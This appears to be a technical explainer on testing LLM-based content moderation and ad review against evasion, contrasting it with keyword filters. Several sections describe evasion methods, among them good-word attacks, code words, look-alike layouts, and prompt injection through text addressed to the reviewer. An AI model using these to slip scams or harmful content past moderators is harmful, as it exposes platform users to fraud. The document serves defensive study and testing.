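# Testing LLM-based content moderation and ad review against evasion, and how its failures differ from those of keyword filters

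## How platforms review posts, listings and ads

Content moderation is deciding which user-submitted material a platform will carry. Social networks moderate posts, marketplaces moderate sellers' listings, and advertising businesses moderate the ads that customers pay them to show. They all publish rules, and they receive far more material than people could read, so software makes most of the decisions. Over 8.3 billion ads broke Google's rules in 2025, according to the company's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*. Older systems match words against lists or score content by its similarity to past violations. Newer ones use large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text, which can take a written rule and a piece of content and return a judgement on whether the content breaks the rule.

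People whose content would fail these checks often change it to get it through. Whether that works depends on what kind of software makes the decision and where that software sits in the sequence of checks.

### From submission to verdict

Suppose someone submits an ad for a sporting-goods shop. The picture shows a popular chain's logo, the text promises steep discounts, and the link leads to an address that resembles the chain's. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported catching a fake shop much like this one while testing its newer AI systems.

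The platform first gathers the material to review. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) uses a typical set of inputs: the ad's text, its images or video, any words that software can read in those images, the destination address, and the text and screenshots of the landing page, which is the page that opens on a click. Platforms also use account data. Google lists account age, behavioural cues and campaign patterns among its signals, and *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (Wallace, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) added the advertiser's chosen target audience and what Google knew about the advertiser's web domain.

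Up to three kinds of automated reviewer may then examine the ad. A keyword filter is a fixed set of word lists, patterns and rules that blocks content matching them. It would block the shop ad if the address were on a list, but not because of a phrase such as "running shoes, 70% off". A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to give content a violation score. It is not given a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how such a classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples share and how they differ from the safe ones, so changing the policy means retraining it. An LLM reviewer is a language model that reads content together with a policy or set of categories and returns a verdict. In the fake-shop case, Meta's system connected a genuine logo with unusually low prices and a suspicious address, each of which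 might look innocent alone.

The last two kinds overlap more than their definitions suggest, because operators also train their LLM reviewers on labelled decisions. An LLM reviewer differs in that its input always includes the rule, or at least a question drawn from it.

At the end of a review, the platform runs the ad, blocks it, or sends the case to a person. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) says that platforms commonly have an automated moderator handle everything first and may send the cases where its confidence is low to people. Search Engine Land's *Google shares AI and human evaluating process for policy violations* notes that Google's decisions can apply to a destination or a whole account, not just the one ad. Facebook has told advertisers, in a passage quoted by Social Media Today, that it may review an ad again after it goes live, and that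 people handle requests for a second review more often than first submissions.

### Thresholds and errors

To use a classifier's score, someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which the reviewer blocks content. The reviewer can then make two kinds of error. A miss (false negative) is violating content that it passes, and a false block (false positive) is permitted content that it rejects. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. An LLM reviewer that answers only yes or no shows no score to compare with a threshold, but its prompt and training also affect the balance between misses and false blocks.

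Ahmed and colleagues at Meta tested several reviewers on about 2,000 ads with expert-corrected labels, asking whether each landing page delivered what the ad promised. A large model given the policy in its prompt, without further training, missed about 3% of the misleading ads and flagged about 48% of the honest ones. The best trained version missed about 7% and flagged about 19%. These rates weight each ad by how common such ads are in practice. The test counted an ad as misleading if any one of several captures of its landing page looked misleading, which raises the rate of false blocks. Even so, an operator who compared only the miss rates would have chosen the model without further training, despite its much higher rate of false blocks.

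Published error rates also need careful reading because they depend on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives "enforcement precision" of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. If precision here has its usual meaning, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, then about one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of everything people posted and the second is a share of what Meta acted on. Neither figure measures how much violating content Meta missed.

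Evasion means changing violating content so that the reviewer passes it while its human audience still gets the message. An ad blurred beyond reading will pass, but it doesn't count as evasion because people can't read it. A reviewer can also miss violating content that nobody tried to disguise.

### What an attacker knows

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker with an ordinary user account and no access to the model, its training data or the moderation logic. The attacker can submit content and see the verdict and, in some systems, a confidence score. Platforms often give a reason too, which honest users need but which also helps attackers. Meta's support assistant, which the company began rolling out worldwide in March 2026, makes it easier for users to find out why their content was removed and how to appeal.

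Even a verdict with no explanation helps anyone who can submit repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues observed that bad advertisers exploit inconsistent enforcement by creating many similar ads in the hope that a few get through. If each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real versions are not independent, since near-copies tend to receive the same verdict, and an advertiser may lose the account after a run of rejections. But the example shows why a per-item miss rate understates what a persistent submitter can achieve.

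Attackers rarely know which model a platform uses, though the press sometimes reports it. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the *Financial Times*, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to move to its own model, Muse Spark. Even with such a report, attackers still don't know the prompt, the thresholds or the earlier checks.

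### Why review happens in stages

Running a large model on an item costs far more and takes longer than matching the item against a word list. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed around this difference. It used an LLM to apply one Google policy, on sexual content that is not "family safe", to image ads. Reviewing every image with the LLM was impractical, so the system first narrowed down which images to send to it.

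To select candidates, the system converted each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together, and picked images near known violations. It also added images from accounts with a record of violations and, in some cases, images that an older, non-LLM model had scored above a threshold. It then removed duplicates, inactive ads and anything already labelled, and sampled the rest for variety, so that one image could represent a cluster of similar ones. Only these representatives went to the LLM, with a question such as whether the image contained sexually suggestive content. The system then copied each answer to similar images, including new arrivals close enough to count as near-duplicates. The labelled images served as examples for the next round of selection.

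Over 30 days, the funnel narrowed 400 million images to about 400,000 for the LLM to review, or one in a thousand. Copying the LLM's verdicts to other ads doubled the number of ads with a violation label. The whole pipeline labelled roughly twice as many images as a non-LLM model, with higher precision, and helped to remove more than 15% of the image-ad impressions (single showings of an ad) that violated that policy. Qiao and colleagues do not report a miss rate for the 399.6 million images that the LLM did not review.

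That omission matters when judging a staged system, because content cleared by the first stage never reaches the LLM. Suppose the first stage sends on a share *s* of the violating ads, and the LLM catches a share *r* of those. If nothing else checks the rest, the system catches *s* × *r* of the violating ads. With illustrative values of 70% for *s* and 95% for *r*, it catches 66.5%. About a third of the violating ads run, although a test of the LLM alone would show a miss rate of 5%. Even a perfect LLM would raise the total only to 70%. An attacker may therefore be able to evade the system by making an ad look unremarkable to the first stage, without having to fool the LLM.

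Copying verdicts across a group of similar images lets a platform block slight variations that someone resubmits after the original is blocked, at almost no cost. But when the LLM misjudges a representative image, the platform copies the error to the whole cluster.

A review stage can also limit the information that reaches the next one. In the design that Ahmed and colleagues tested, one model writes separate text summaries of the ad and its landing page, and a second model applies the policy to those summaries alone. The second model, however capable, can't consider details that the summaries omit. Ahmed and colleagues found that general-purpose summaries tend to leave out details that the verdict depends on, so they trained the summariser to correct for this.

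An LLM stage can also protect good advertisers from over-flagging. Because running an LLM on every advertiser was "prohibitively expensive", Wallace and colleagues chose advertisers whose ads the ordinary classifiers seemed to flag too often, and gave the model a profile of each. In a small hand-checked sample, 97% of the advertisers that the model cleared were compliant. The other 3% are a different kind of miss, in which the LLM would clear an advertiser that the cheaper classifiers had rightly flagged.

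OpenAI stages its checks in much the same way. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it against a detailed policy. OpenAI tunes the classifiers for high recall, meaning few misses, which is sensible because the reasoning model reviews their false alarms.

### How far LLM review has spread

The one-in-a-thousand ratio is out of date. Google now runs Gemini-based tools across its ad review and contrasts them with "earlier keyword-based systems". By the end of 2025 it was reviewing most Responsive Search Ads at the moment of submission. Google assembles these ads from headlines and descriptions that the advertiser supplies. Keerat Sharma, a Google vice president, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by WTOP, that analysing an ad's material used to take seconds or minutes and can now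 take milliseconds. Neither statement gives the share of ads that a full-size language model processes, and smaller models could be doing much of the review at those speeds.

Meta's shift has been more abrupt. In May 2025 it wrote that it was beginning to see LLMs outperform people in "select policy areas" (quoted by WYSU, 2025). In March 2026 it announced a move to more advanced AI over the next few years; Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are LLM-based. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises "AI-first enforcement" only where the new systems have consistently beaten the old ones in testing, and says people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. By June, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation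 instead of human reviewers*, LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests, and Meta wanted them to handle 90% for certain content types by the end of the year. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that the plan covers ads as well as posts.

How well this works is in dispute. Meta credits LLMs with a fall in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. In a broader test, the system that caught the fake sports shop cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%, leaving most of those views in place. Meta also claims that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays employees' complaints to the *Guardian* about frequent wrongful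 removals and particular trouble outside English. Both accounts could be true, since Meta's percentages are averages and its reply gave no breakdown by language.

Smaller platforms can now do the same without building a model. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The operator supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule against discussing cheats and apply it that day. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes the models as text-only, so an image ad would need converting to text first. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the models, and that the models are too slow and costly to run on everything a platform carries. Attackers can also download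 the same model and practise evading it in private, without leaving a record of rejected submissions.

### Ads, listings and posts

Advertisers pay to reach a chosen audience, so a scammer who gets an ad through review can reach that audience within hours, and can afford many accounts and many versions of the ad if the victims pay enough. The reviewer has plenty of evidence, and has time to examine it because the ad waits for approval. But the advertiser controls some of that evidence, and may change the landing page after the review or show the reviewer a different page from the one the public sees, a practice called cloaking.

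The Google and Meta documents cover ads and posts, so these points about marketplace listings are inferred from their format. To make a sale, a seller needs strangers to find the item by searching and recognise it, which limits how much the seller can disguise the wording. The reviewer gets a title, photographs, a price, a category and the seller's record, often with no outside page to check.

Posts are free to publish and can bring their authors attention, influence or contact with buyers. They may be written in a code that only the author and intended readers understand. Meta lists regional code words, emoji meanings and slang among the things its newer systems have to follow. The reviewer may have only one short line to judge. Unlike ads, posts don't have to be approved before they appear. Some are reviewed only after a user reports them, when people have already read them, and Meta's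 technology may then decide the case without a human reviewer.

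## How keyword filters fail, and how language-model reviewers fail differently

A scammer might run the ad "Crypto giveaway today: send one coin, get two back" and send nothing back. A platform could block the ad with a rule that matches two of its words, or with a language model that recognises the offer as implausible. Either would probably catch the ad as written, but once the scammer starts changing it, the two fail at different points because they process text differently.

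### Normalise, match, decide

A keyword filter first normalises the text, converting variant characters, spacing and encodings to one standard form. It changes capitals to lowercase, strips accents, and replaces look-alike characters with the letters they imitate, so a zero becomes an "o". It then compares the result with its lists, whose entries can be whole words, fragments of words or patterns, such as any phone number with a certain prefix. Finally, it applies a decision rule, which for the crypto ad might be to block anything that contains both "crypto" and "giveaway".

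Without normalisation, the lists would be too long to be practical. Suppose a scammer has three look-alikes for each letter of "giveaway". Each of the eight positions then has four options, counting the original letter, so the word has 4⁸ = 65,536 spellings. Normalisation can turn all of them back into "giveaway" with a table of 21 substitutions, three for each of the word's seven different letters. The same table works for any other word made of those letters.

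A synonym gets around all of this. "Airdrop" is another word for handing out free crypto tokens, but it is spelled nothing like "giveaway", so someone has to think of it and write a new rule.

Substitution tables can undo only some of the respellings people use. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) lists five versions of "vacuna", the Spanish word for vaccine, from COVID-19 disinformation. One replaces each "a" with a 4, which a table can undo. Another puts full stops between the letters, which needs a separate rule. A third begins with "b", which Spanish speakers pronounce like "v", but a table that merged the two letters would also merge "votar" (to vote) with "botar" (to throw away). A fourth swaps the first and last syllables, which no letter-by-letter table can repair.

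The precision of a keyword filter also helps people evade it. If a single word causes the block, the submitter can find it by testing half of the remaining text each time. Four submissions are enough for a sixteen-word ad.

### Blocking innocent text

Each of these steps can produce false blocks. A table that turns "5" into "s" converts the phone model "A55" into a vulgar word, so the filter blocks legitimate listings for the phone. A filter that deletes spaces to catch spaced-out words will find "sex" inside "this exchange". Matching fragments instead of whole words blocks people who mention Essex, but matching only whole words misses a banned word with an extra letter on the end.

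A keyword filter doesn't take meaning into account, so it blocks a police warning about crypto giveaways along with the scam. The operator can exempt ads that contain "police" or "warning", but then a scammer can add one of those words. Stricter normalisation and broader matching reduce misses but increase false blocks, much as lowering a threshold does.

### What people did when platforms banned words

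People have long evaded word lists by changing their wording. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes a 2015 study of political activists in China who got past keyword matching on the social network Weibo by using homophones, words that sound like the censored ones but are written with different characters. A table of visual look-alikes would not catch these. The filter would need a table of pronunciations, which would also make it flag many innocent words that sound the same.

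The best-known study of the effect concerns Instagram, which had stopped returning search results for several tags that promoted eating disorders and had put warnings on others. Users responded by misspelling the tags. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor and colleagues, 2016) is named after one of these misspellings and draws on 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Posts under such variants mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community did, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). That comparison alone can't establish the further claim in the university's headline, that banning words makes matters worse, because the people most committed to the banned content may also have been the most likely to follow it to a new tag. It does show that the ban left some of the most worrying posts in circulation under tags it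 didn't cover.

Two years later, Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) described how users, after a period of adding letters to banned tags, had begun to leave out hashtags and other textual clues altogether. Keyword filters can't catch such posts because they have no telltale text to match.

On TikTok the habit became known as "algospeak", which Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, define as deliberately shortening, misspelling or substituting particular words when posting on social media. Daniel Klug, quoted in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, says that TikTok soon catches on to a respelling and people move to new codes, images or gestures. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) calls the problem "self-compounding",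 since a uniform ban on a term leads people to create the next one. Some of the replacements it describes are nonverbal, such as pictures of deer and fawns, which can stand for an ideal of frailty.

Many people who write in algospeak have broken no rule. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropology professor, told the University of Illinois news bureau that TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts for mentioning subjects such as suicide, race or sexuality, and that this affects already marginalised users most. She calls their use of algospeak "linguistic self-censorship". If a platform adds their substitute words to its keyword list, it repeats the false blocks that led them to invent the substitutes.

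Evasive writing has to stay readable to people, which limits how much a writer can disguise it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, point out that algospeak reverses the usual aim of secret writing because it has to exclude machines while staying clear to a large human audience. The more a writer changes, the fewer readers can follow, and eventually most of them lose the message. How much a writer can change depends on how much the writer and readers already share, so a close-knit group can use a code that the audience of an ad would not understand.

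### When each word carries a weight

A word list either bans a word or allows it. Statistical spam filters, an early form of trained classifier dating from the late 1990s, instead give each word a weight. Attacks on these filters showed that a sender could get a message through by adding words without changing the existing ones, which doesn't work against a word list.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied the most popular kind, the naive Bayes filter. It learns from labelled email how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate messages, and scores a new message with this sum:

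score = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legit)]

The first term compares the overall amounts of spam and legitimate email. The second adds up the evidence from the message's features, most of which are words. A word raises the score if it is more common in spam than in legitimate email, and lowers it if it is less common. The filter blocks the message if the score is above the threshold.

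Suppose the threshold is 2 and the crypto ad scores 3.5. A good-word attack adds legitimate-sounding words to lower the score. Three such words, with weights of −0.5, −0.6 and −0.5, would bring it down to 1.9, and the ad would pass with its offer intact.

Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They set each filter to block 10% of legitimate email and worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker with no access to the filter could do this with 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, by choosing words common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers had already used them so much that the filters treated them as signs of spam.

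Attackers who could send test messages and see the verdicts did much better. After a few thousand tests, they needed 59 words against naive Bayes and 20 against maximum entropy. After more than 60,000 tests, they needed only 29 and 9. The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam on normal email, but it was easier to defeat with tests because it gave some words very large weights.

Lowd and Meek argued that making the verdicts inconsistent would not have helped much, since an attacker can repeat each test and average the answers. In a simulated attack, the original filters let through between 63% and nearly 100% of the spam they had previously blocked. After retraining on examples of the attack, they blocked about as much as before. But the experiment tested the retrained filters against the same word lists, and an attacker could look for new ones. Learning from an attacker's messages can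 also make a filter block more legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which this happened to a filter poisoned with misleading messages.

The same approach worked on classifiers for hate speech. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested seven of them using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false blocks. Adding between 10 and 50 common words to hateful messages cut one classifier's score from 0.75 to 0.48. The researchers then removed all the spaces from each message and added the word "love". The five classifiers that worked with whole words dropped to 0.01 or lower, because they treated the message without spaces as one long unknown word and recognized only "love". Two classifiers that worked with short runs of characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.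 The same change lowered the scores of nine insulting sentences on Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, from at least 0.88 to below 0.40.

Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the weakness to filters that simply add up word weights, which lets ordinary words offset hateful ones. Adding ordinary words to a hateful message doesn't make it acceptable, although hateful words do make an ordinary message hateful. Adding up weights can also lead a filter to flag harmless text. Putting a curse word into "You are great" raised the sentence's Perspective score from 0.03 to 0.82.

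An LLM reviewer has no fixed weight for each word, so nobody can compile a list of words that each lower a text's score by a known amount. Surrounding text still affects its verdict, but less predictably.

### Characters become tokens

A language model works on numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The available tokens come from strings that are frequent in a large sample of text. The ordinary spelling of "giveaway" may therefore become one or two tokens, while a version with digits or foreign look-alike letters breaks into several uncommon fragments. The two versions look almost the same on a screen, but the model receives quite different numbers for them and can connect them only through patterns it learned in training.

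Language models can often read respelled words, because the web is full of them. Fillies and colleagues took 20 false statements about COVID-19, altered up to about half the words in each, and asked seven LLMs whether the results contained misinformation. Replacing letters with look-alike characters had little effect. For six of the seven models, the estimated amount of alteration needed to get half the statements through was more than the test's maximum. Sound-alike spellings were only slightly more effective at evading the models. A keyword filter needs a table entry for each of these tricks, whereas the models handled them without any.

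The conversion to tokens also discards information that readers use. Bold type, colour and highlighting usually vanish. Line breaks and spaces may survive as tokens, but the model receives them in a single sequence and has to infer how the text looks. Yang and colleagues exploited this by arranging harmful words to stand out visually within harmless text, which cut detection to below 1% on the systems they tested. Models also have a limit on how much text they can take at once, and an operator may set a lower one to save money. If the operator cuts a long listing to fit, the model doesn't review the rest.

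### Tokens become a representation

The model next turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises these lists through many layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one token to another. By the end, the numbers for "coin" in "send one coin, get two back" differ from those for "coin" in a collector's listing because they reflect the words nearby. Together, the lists form the model's representation of the text. Two sentences with no words in common can have similar representations if their meanings are similar, so an LLM reviewer can catch a reworded scam that no rule anticipated.

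A representation built from past text has trouble with new meanings. If a group of sellers adopts an innocent word as a code after the model's training ends, the model has only the innocent meaning to go on, plus whatever the context gives away. In the COVID-19 test, code words were by far the most effective kind of change. On six of the models, between 1.7 and 2.7 of them per statement were enough to get half the statements through. (For the seventh, GPT-4o-mini, Fillies and colleagues report 2.7 in one place and 3.7 in another.)

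It is unclear how much of this was evasion, because no human readers took part. When the researchers replaced one key word with a code word, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original only 40% of the time. If people did no better, many of the statements that passed had also lost their message. The test was small, and the researchers asked the model about misinformation in general without giving it a platform's policy.

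A language-model reviewer may flag a text without fully understanding it. When emoji replaced words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept flagging most statements at every level of substitution, although after about three substitutions it could no longer recover most of the replaced words. It was evidently responding to something other than the recovered meaning, perhaps the remaining words or the odd style. A reviewer that reacts to odd style would catch some evasion, but would also tend to block people who merely write that way.

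Small changes that preserve a text's meaning can also move its representation across a classifier's decision boundary. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) searched for word swaps that would reverse the verdicts of four trained classifiers, using full access to the classifiers' internals. In one insult, replacing "observations" with "terms" changed the verdict from toxic to non-toxic. Swaps could also cause false blocks. A permitted complaint about the American immigration system became "toxic" when "USA" was changed to "us". The search succeeded on 33% to 69% of the texts, depending on the classifier. The abstract's claim of "near-zero accuracy" is hard to reconcile with those rates unless it counts only the texts on which the search succeeded.

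Much of the weakness came from single attention heads. Switching off one head in one classifier restored 70 percentage points of accuracy on the altered texts. In Llama Guard 2, a language model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe, one head accounted for 37 points. According to the abstract, switching off such a head lowers accuracy on unaltered text by no more than 0.6 points. However, when Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off the first classifier's vulnerable head and tested the classifier on a balanced set of ordinary examples, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 68.3%, so it also relied heavily on that head for ordinary text.

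This kind of search requires the model's weights, so an attacker can't run it directly on a commercial reviewer, but can run it on any model that is free to download.

### The representation and the policy produce a verdict

An LLM reviewer processes the policy and the content as one sequence of tokens. It uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Llama Guard 2 gives its verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", in the first token it produces. Other reviewers write their reasoning first, and each token they write becomes part of the input for the next.

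The policy's wording can also cause errors. A rule against "unrealistic returns" clearly covers a promise to double a coin's value in a day, but whether it covers 12% a year depends on how the model interprets "unrealistic", and a slightly different prompt may change that interpretation. When the model assigns similar probabilities to the two verdicts, a trivial edit to the ad can reverse the result.

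Sometimes an ad can get past a language-model reviewer without being edited. Many systems choose the next token partly at random, so the same ad can fail on one run and pass on the next. Operators can turn this randomness off, but small differences in how servers group and round their calculations may still change a close verdict. Fillies and colleagues turned it off but still put each question to each model three times and took the majority answer. A supplier's update to the model can also change verdicts, even when the platform's policy stays the same.

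An LLM reviewer reads the policy and the content as one sequence of tokens. This also exposes it to prompt injection, where the content includes text that the model may treat as an instruction. A keyword filter stores its rules separately from the ad, so nothing written in the ad can change them. Developers of LLM reviewers mark off the policy and the content and train models not to follow instructions in the content, which reduces the risk of injection but does not remove it.

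When a language-model reviewer writes out its reasoning, people can check it against the policy. But the same model writes the explanation, which may leave out what determined the verdict. For the insult above, a reviewer might have given a plausible reason for passing the sentence, even though the actual cause was one neutral noun.

### One scam, two reviewers

Suppose the keyword filter has its rule about "crypto" and "giveaway", a table of look-alike letters, and a list of phone numbers from past scams. The LLM reviewer has a policy that forbids promises of implausible returns on money sent. The filter's verdicts below follow from its rules. The LLM's verdicts are predictions based on the evidence so far, and a real model might decide any of these cases differently.

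The filter and the LLM both block the original ad. If the scammer changes some letters to digits, the filter uses its table to restore them and blocks the ad again, and the LLM probably still recognises the words. The scammer then rewrites the ad as "Whatever you transfer before midnight comes back doubled." The filter allows this version because it has no rule for any of those words, but the LLM should block it because the promise is the same. The filter wrongly blocks the police warning about crypto giveaways, which the LLM should allow.

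If the scammer and a circle of regular victims have agreed on a code in which the offer sounds like gardening advice, the keyword filter and the LLM will probably both pass it. The code works for a private group but is less useful in an ad, because strangers would see only gardening advice. If the scammer instead keeps the offer plain and adds a passage addressed to the reviewer, such as a claim of prior approval, the LLM's verdict might change, but the filter's won't.

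Finally, the scammer tries an ad that says only "Questions about Saturday's event? Call us", followed by a phone number on the filter's blocklist. The filter strips out the spaces and dashes, finds the number and blocks the ad. The LLM has no basis for blocking the ad unless the operator has given it the same list or a tool for looking up numbers.

| | Keyword filter | LLM reviewer |
|---|---|---|
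| What triggers a miss | Words, spellings or patterns that no rule covers | Wording, context or layout that shifts the representation, or a meaning the model never learned |
| Does the same text always get the same verdict? | Yes, until someone edits the rules | Not always; it can vary between runs and after model updates |
| Can the operator list the failures? | Largely, since the rules settle what will pass | No, only estimate how common they are by testing |
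| Is one repair local? | Yes, a new rule affects only text that matches it | Seldom; a new prompt or further training can change unrelated verdicts |
| Can anyone explain the cause? | Yes, by pointing to the rule that matched or the lack of one | Only partly; the model's stated reason may not be the real one |
| Do platforms share the failures? | When they share lists, or all lack the same rule | Often, when they use the same or similar models |
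| Can the content address the reviewer? | No | Yes, through prompt injection |

The effects of a repair are easier to predict for a keyword filter than for an LLM reviewer. When the reworded scam gets past the filter, the operator can add a rule for "comes back doubled", run it against last month's ads, and see every verdict that would change. If an LLM reviewer misses a similar ad, the operator might add a sentence to the policy about offers to double money, but that sentence becomes part of the input for every ad. It may catch the scam and also start blocking employers who advertise that they match pension contributions, which the operator can only find out by testing a large sample again. Retraining is no more predictable. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that, for one collection of comments, switching off the vulnerable heads worked at least as well as training on attacked examples, while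 for another, adding altered texts to the training data worked best.

A single miss matters more when different models share the same weakness. In the test by Fillies and colleagues, the kind of change mattered more than the choice of model. Code words got past all seven models, while look-alike letters got past hardly any. A scammer who finds wording that works on one platform therefore has some reason to try it on others, although how well such content transfers varies considerably between tests. Word lists differ more between platforms because each operator has added rules after its own incidents, but a brand-new synonym will be missing from all of them.

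A keyword filter is still the better tool for anything a platform can identify exactly. A known scam domain or phone number has one standard form, so the filter catches it reliably in every ad, at almost no cost, whatever else the ad contains. To evade the block, the scammer has to get a new number or domain, or hide the old one behind a redirecting link, and the replacement works only until someone adds it to the list.

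## Setting up a test: what counts as evasion and how to compute the rate

To find out how often people can evade an LLM reviewer, an operator has to submit violating content, change it, and count what passes. The same results can produce several quite different evasion rates, and published tests don't all report the same one.

### Before changing any content

A tester first chooses and then holds constant the written policy, the prompt that contains it, the model version and, if the reviewer gives scores, the threshold. If any of these changes during the test, the tester can't tell whether a higher evasion rate came from a better attack or a weaker reviewer.

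The policy has to be clear enough for experts to agree on what breaks it, because the rest of the test depends on their rulings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true standard for success from the judge that a test uses in practice, which is often a cheaper and less accurate model. The paper is about jailbreaking, which means writing prompts to make a chatbot give harmful answers, but its points about measurement apply to evasion too.

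The tester then collects violating and permitted items, and experts check every label against the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of prompts that another group had written to break the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI. They judged that, of the ten prompts on political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The group that wrote the prompts had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that OpenAI's models were vulnerable. Wrong labels distort a moderation test in the same way, because the tester records a miss when the reviewer correctly passes an allowed ad that was labelled as violating.

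Some permitted items should resemble violations, such as the police warning about crypto giveaways. Others should have the same kinds of changes as the violating items, since an honest shop may also write its ads in emoji or unusual lettering. Without these, a reviewer that blocked everything odd-looking would score very well.

Next, the tester submits every item unchanged. The share of violating items that pass is the direct miss rate, and the share of permitted items that the reviewer blocks is the false block rate. If verdicts vary between runs, the tester submits each item several times.

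The tester must also decide how many tries the attacker gets, and whether the attacker sees a score or a reason as well as the verdict. Some attackers tune their content on a different model and submit only the finished version. A test of that approach measures transfer between models. These choices should match what the platform reveals and how many rejected ads it allows from one account.

### Changing the ads and checking that people still understand them

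While applying the changes, the tester should save every version with its verdict, including those that failed. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the data others had saved was not detailed enough to reanalyse. If the aim is to find out whether a technique works in general, the tester should also develop it on one group of ads and measure it on another, because a technique refined on fifty ads may work only on those fifty.

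People then judge whether each rewrite keeps the original intent, and skipping this step can greatly inflate the rate. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that swap words for supposed synonyms until a trained classifier changes its label. In one film review, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The averages were 3.28 for the first program and 2.70 for the second, both below the paper's proposed minimum of 4. When Morris and colleagues tightened the first program's limits on meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

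In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) had five people rate each pair of original and changed texts, some of them hateful or offensive tweets. They concluded that testers should discard up to 70% of the examples that such attacks generate, because the changed text loses the original meaning. LLMs rewrite text more fluently than these attack programs, so they probably lose the meaning less often, but a fluent rewrite can still drop the offer that made an ad a scam.

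Morris and colleagues warn against asking judges how similar two texts are, because people may call sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They recommend asking whether the changes preserve the meaning. For evasion, that question may still be too lenient, because judges see the original ad and its audience never does. Someone who has just read "send one coin, get two back" may detect the offer in a rewrite that would mean nothing to a stranger. It is safer to show judges the changed ad alone, ask what it offers, and only then show the original.

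Some earlier tests took precautions of this kind. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), three judges classified each changed text without seeing its label, and 94% of their classifications of film reviews were correct. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test in which a separate group rated the changed texts, so the ratings did not depend on writers who already knew the intended meaning. Judges can also misreport how much they recognised, so Yang and colleagues had participants type out the harmful words they found.

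The judges should know about as much as the intended audience does. If a drug seller's code baffles ordinary survey participants but is obvious to regular buyers, a test that uses those participants as judges would understate the evasion rate.

### Three rates from one test

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 violating ads and 300 pass unchanged. The tester then changes all 1,000 and resubmits them, and 560 pass. The judges find that 60 of these no longer convey the message, which leaves 500. Of the 700 ads that the reviewer originally caught, 240 now pass and still convey their message.

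| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct miss rate | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% | How many violating ads pass as written? |
| Raw pass rate after changes | 560 ÷ 1,000 = 56% | How many changed ads pass, including those that no longer make sense? |
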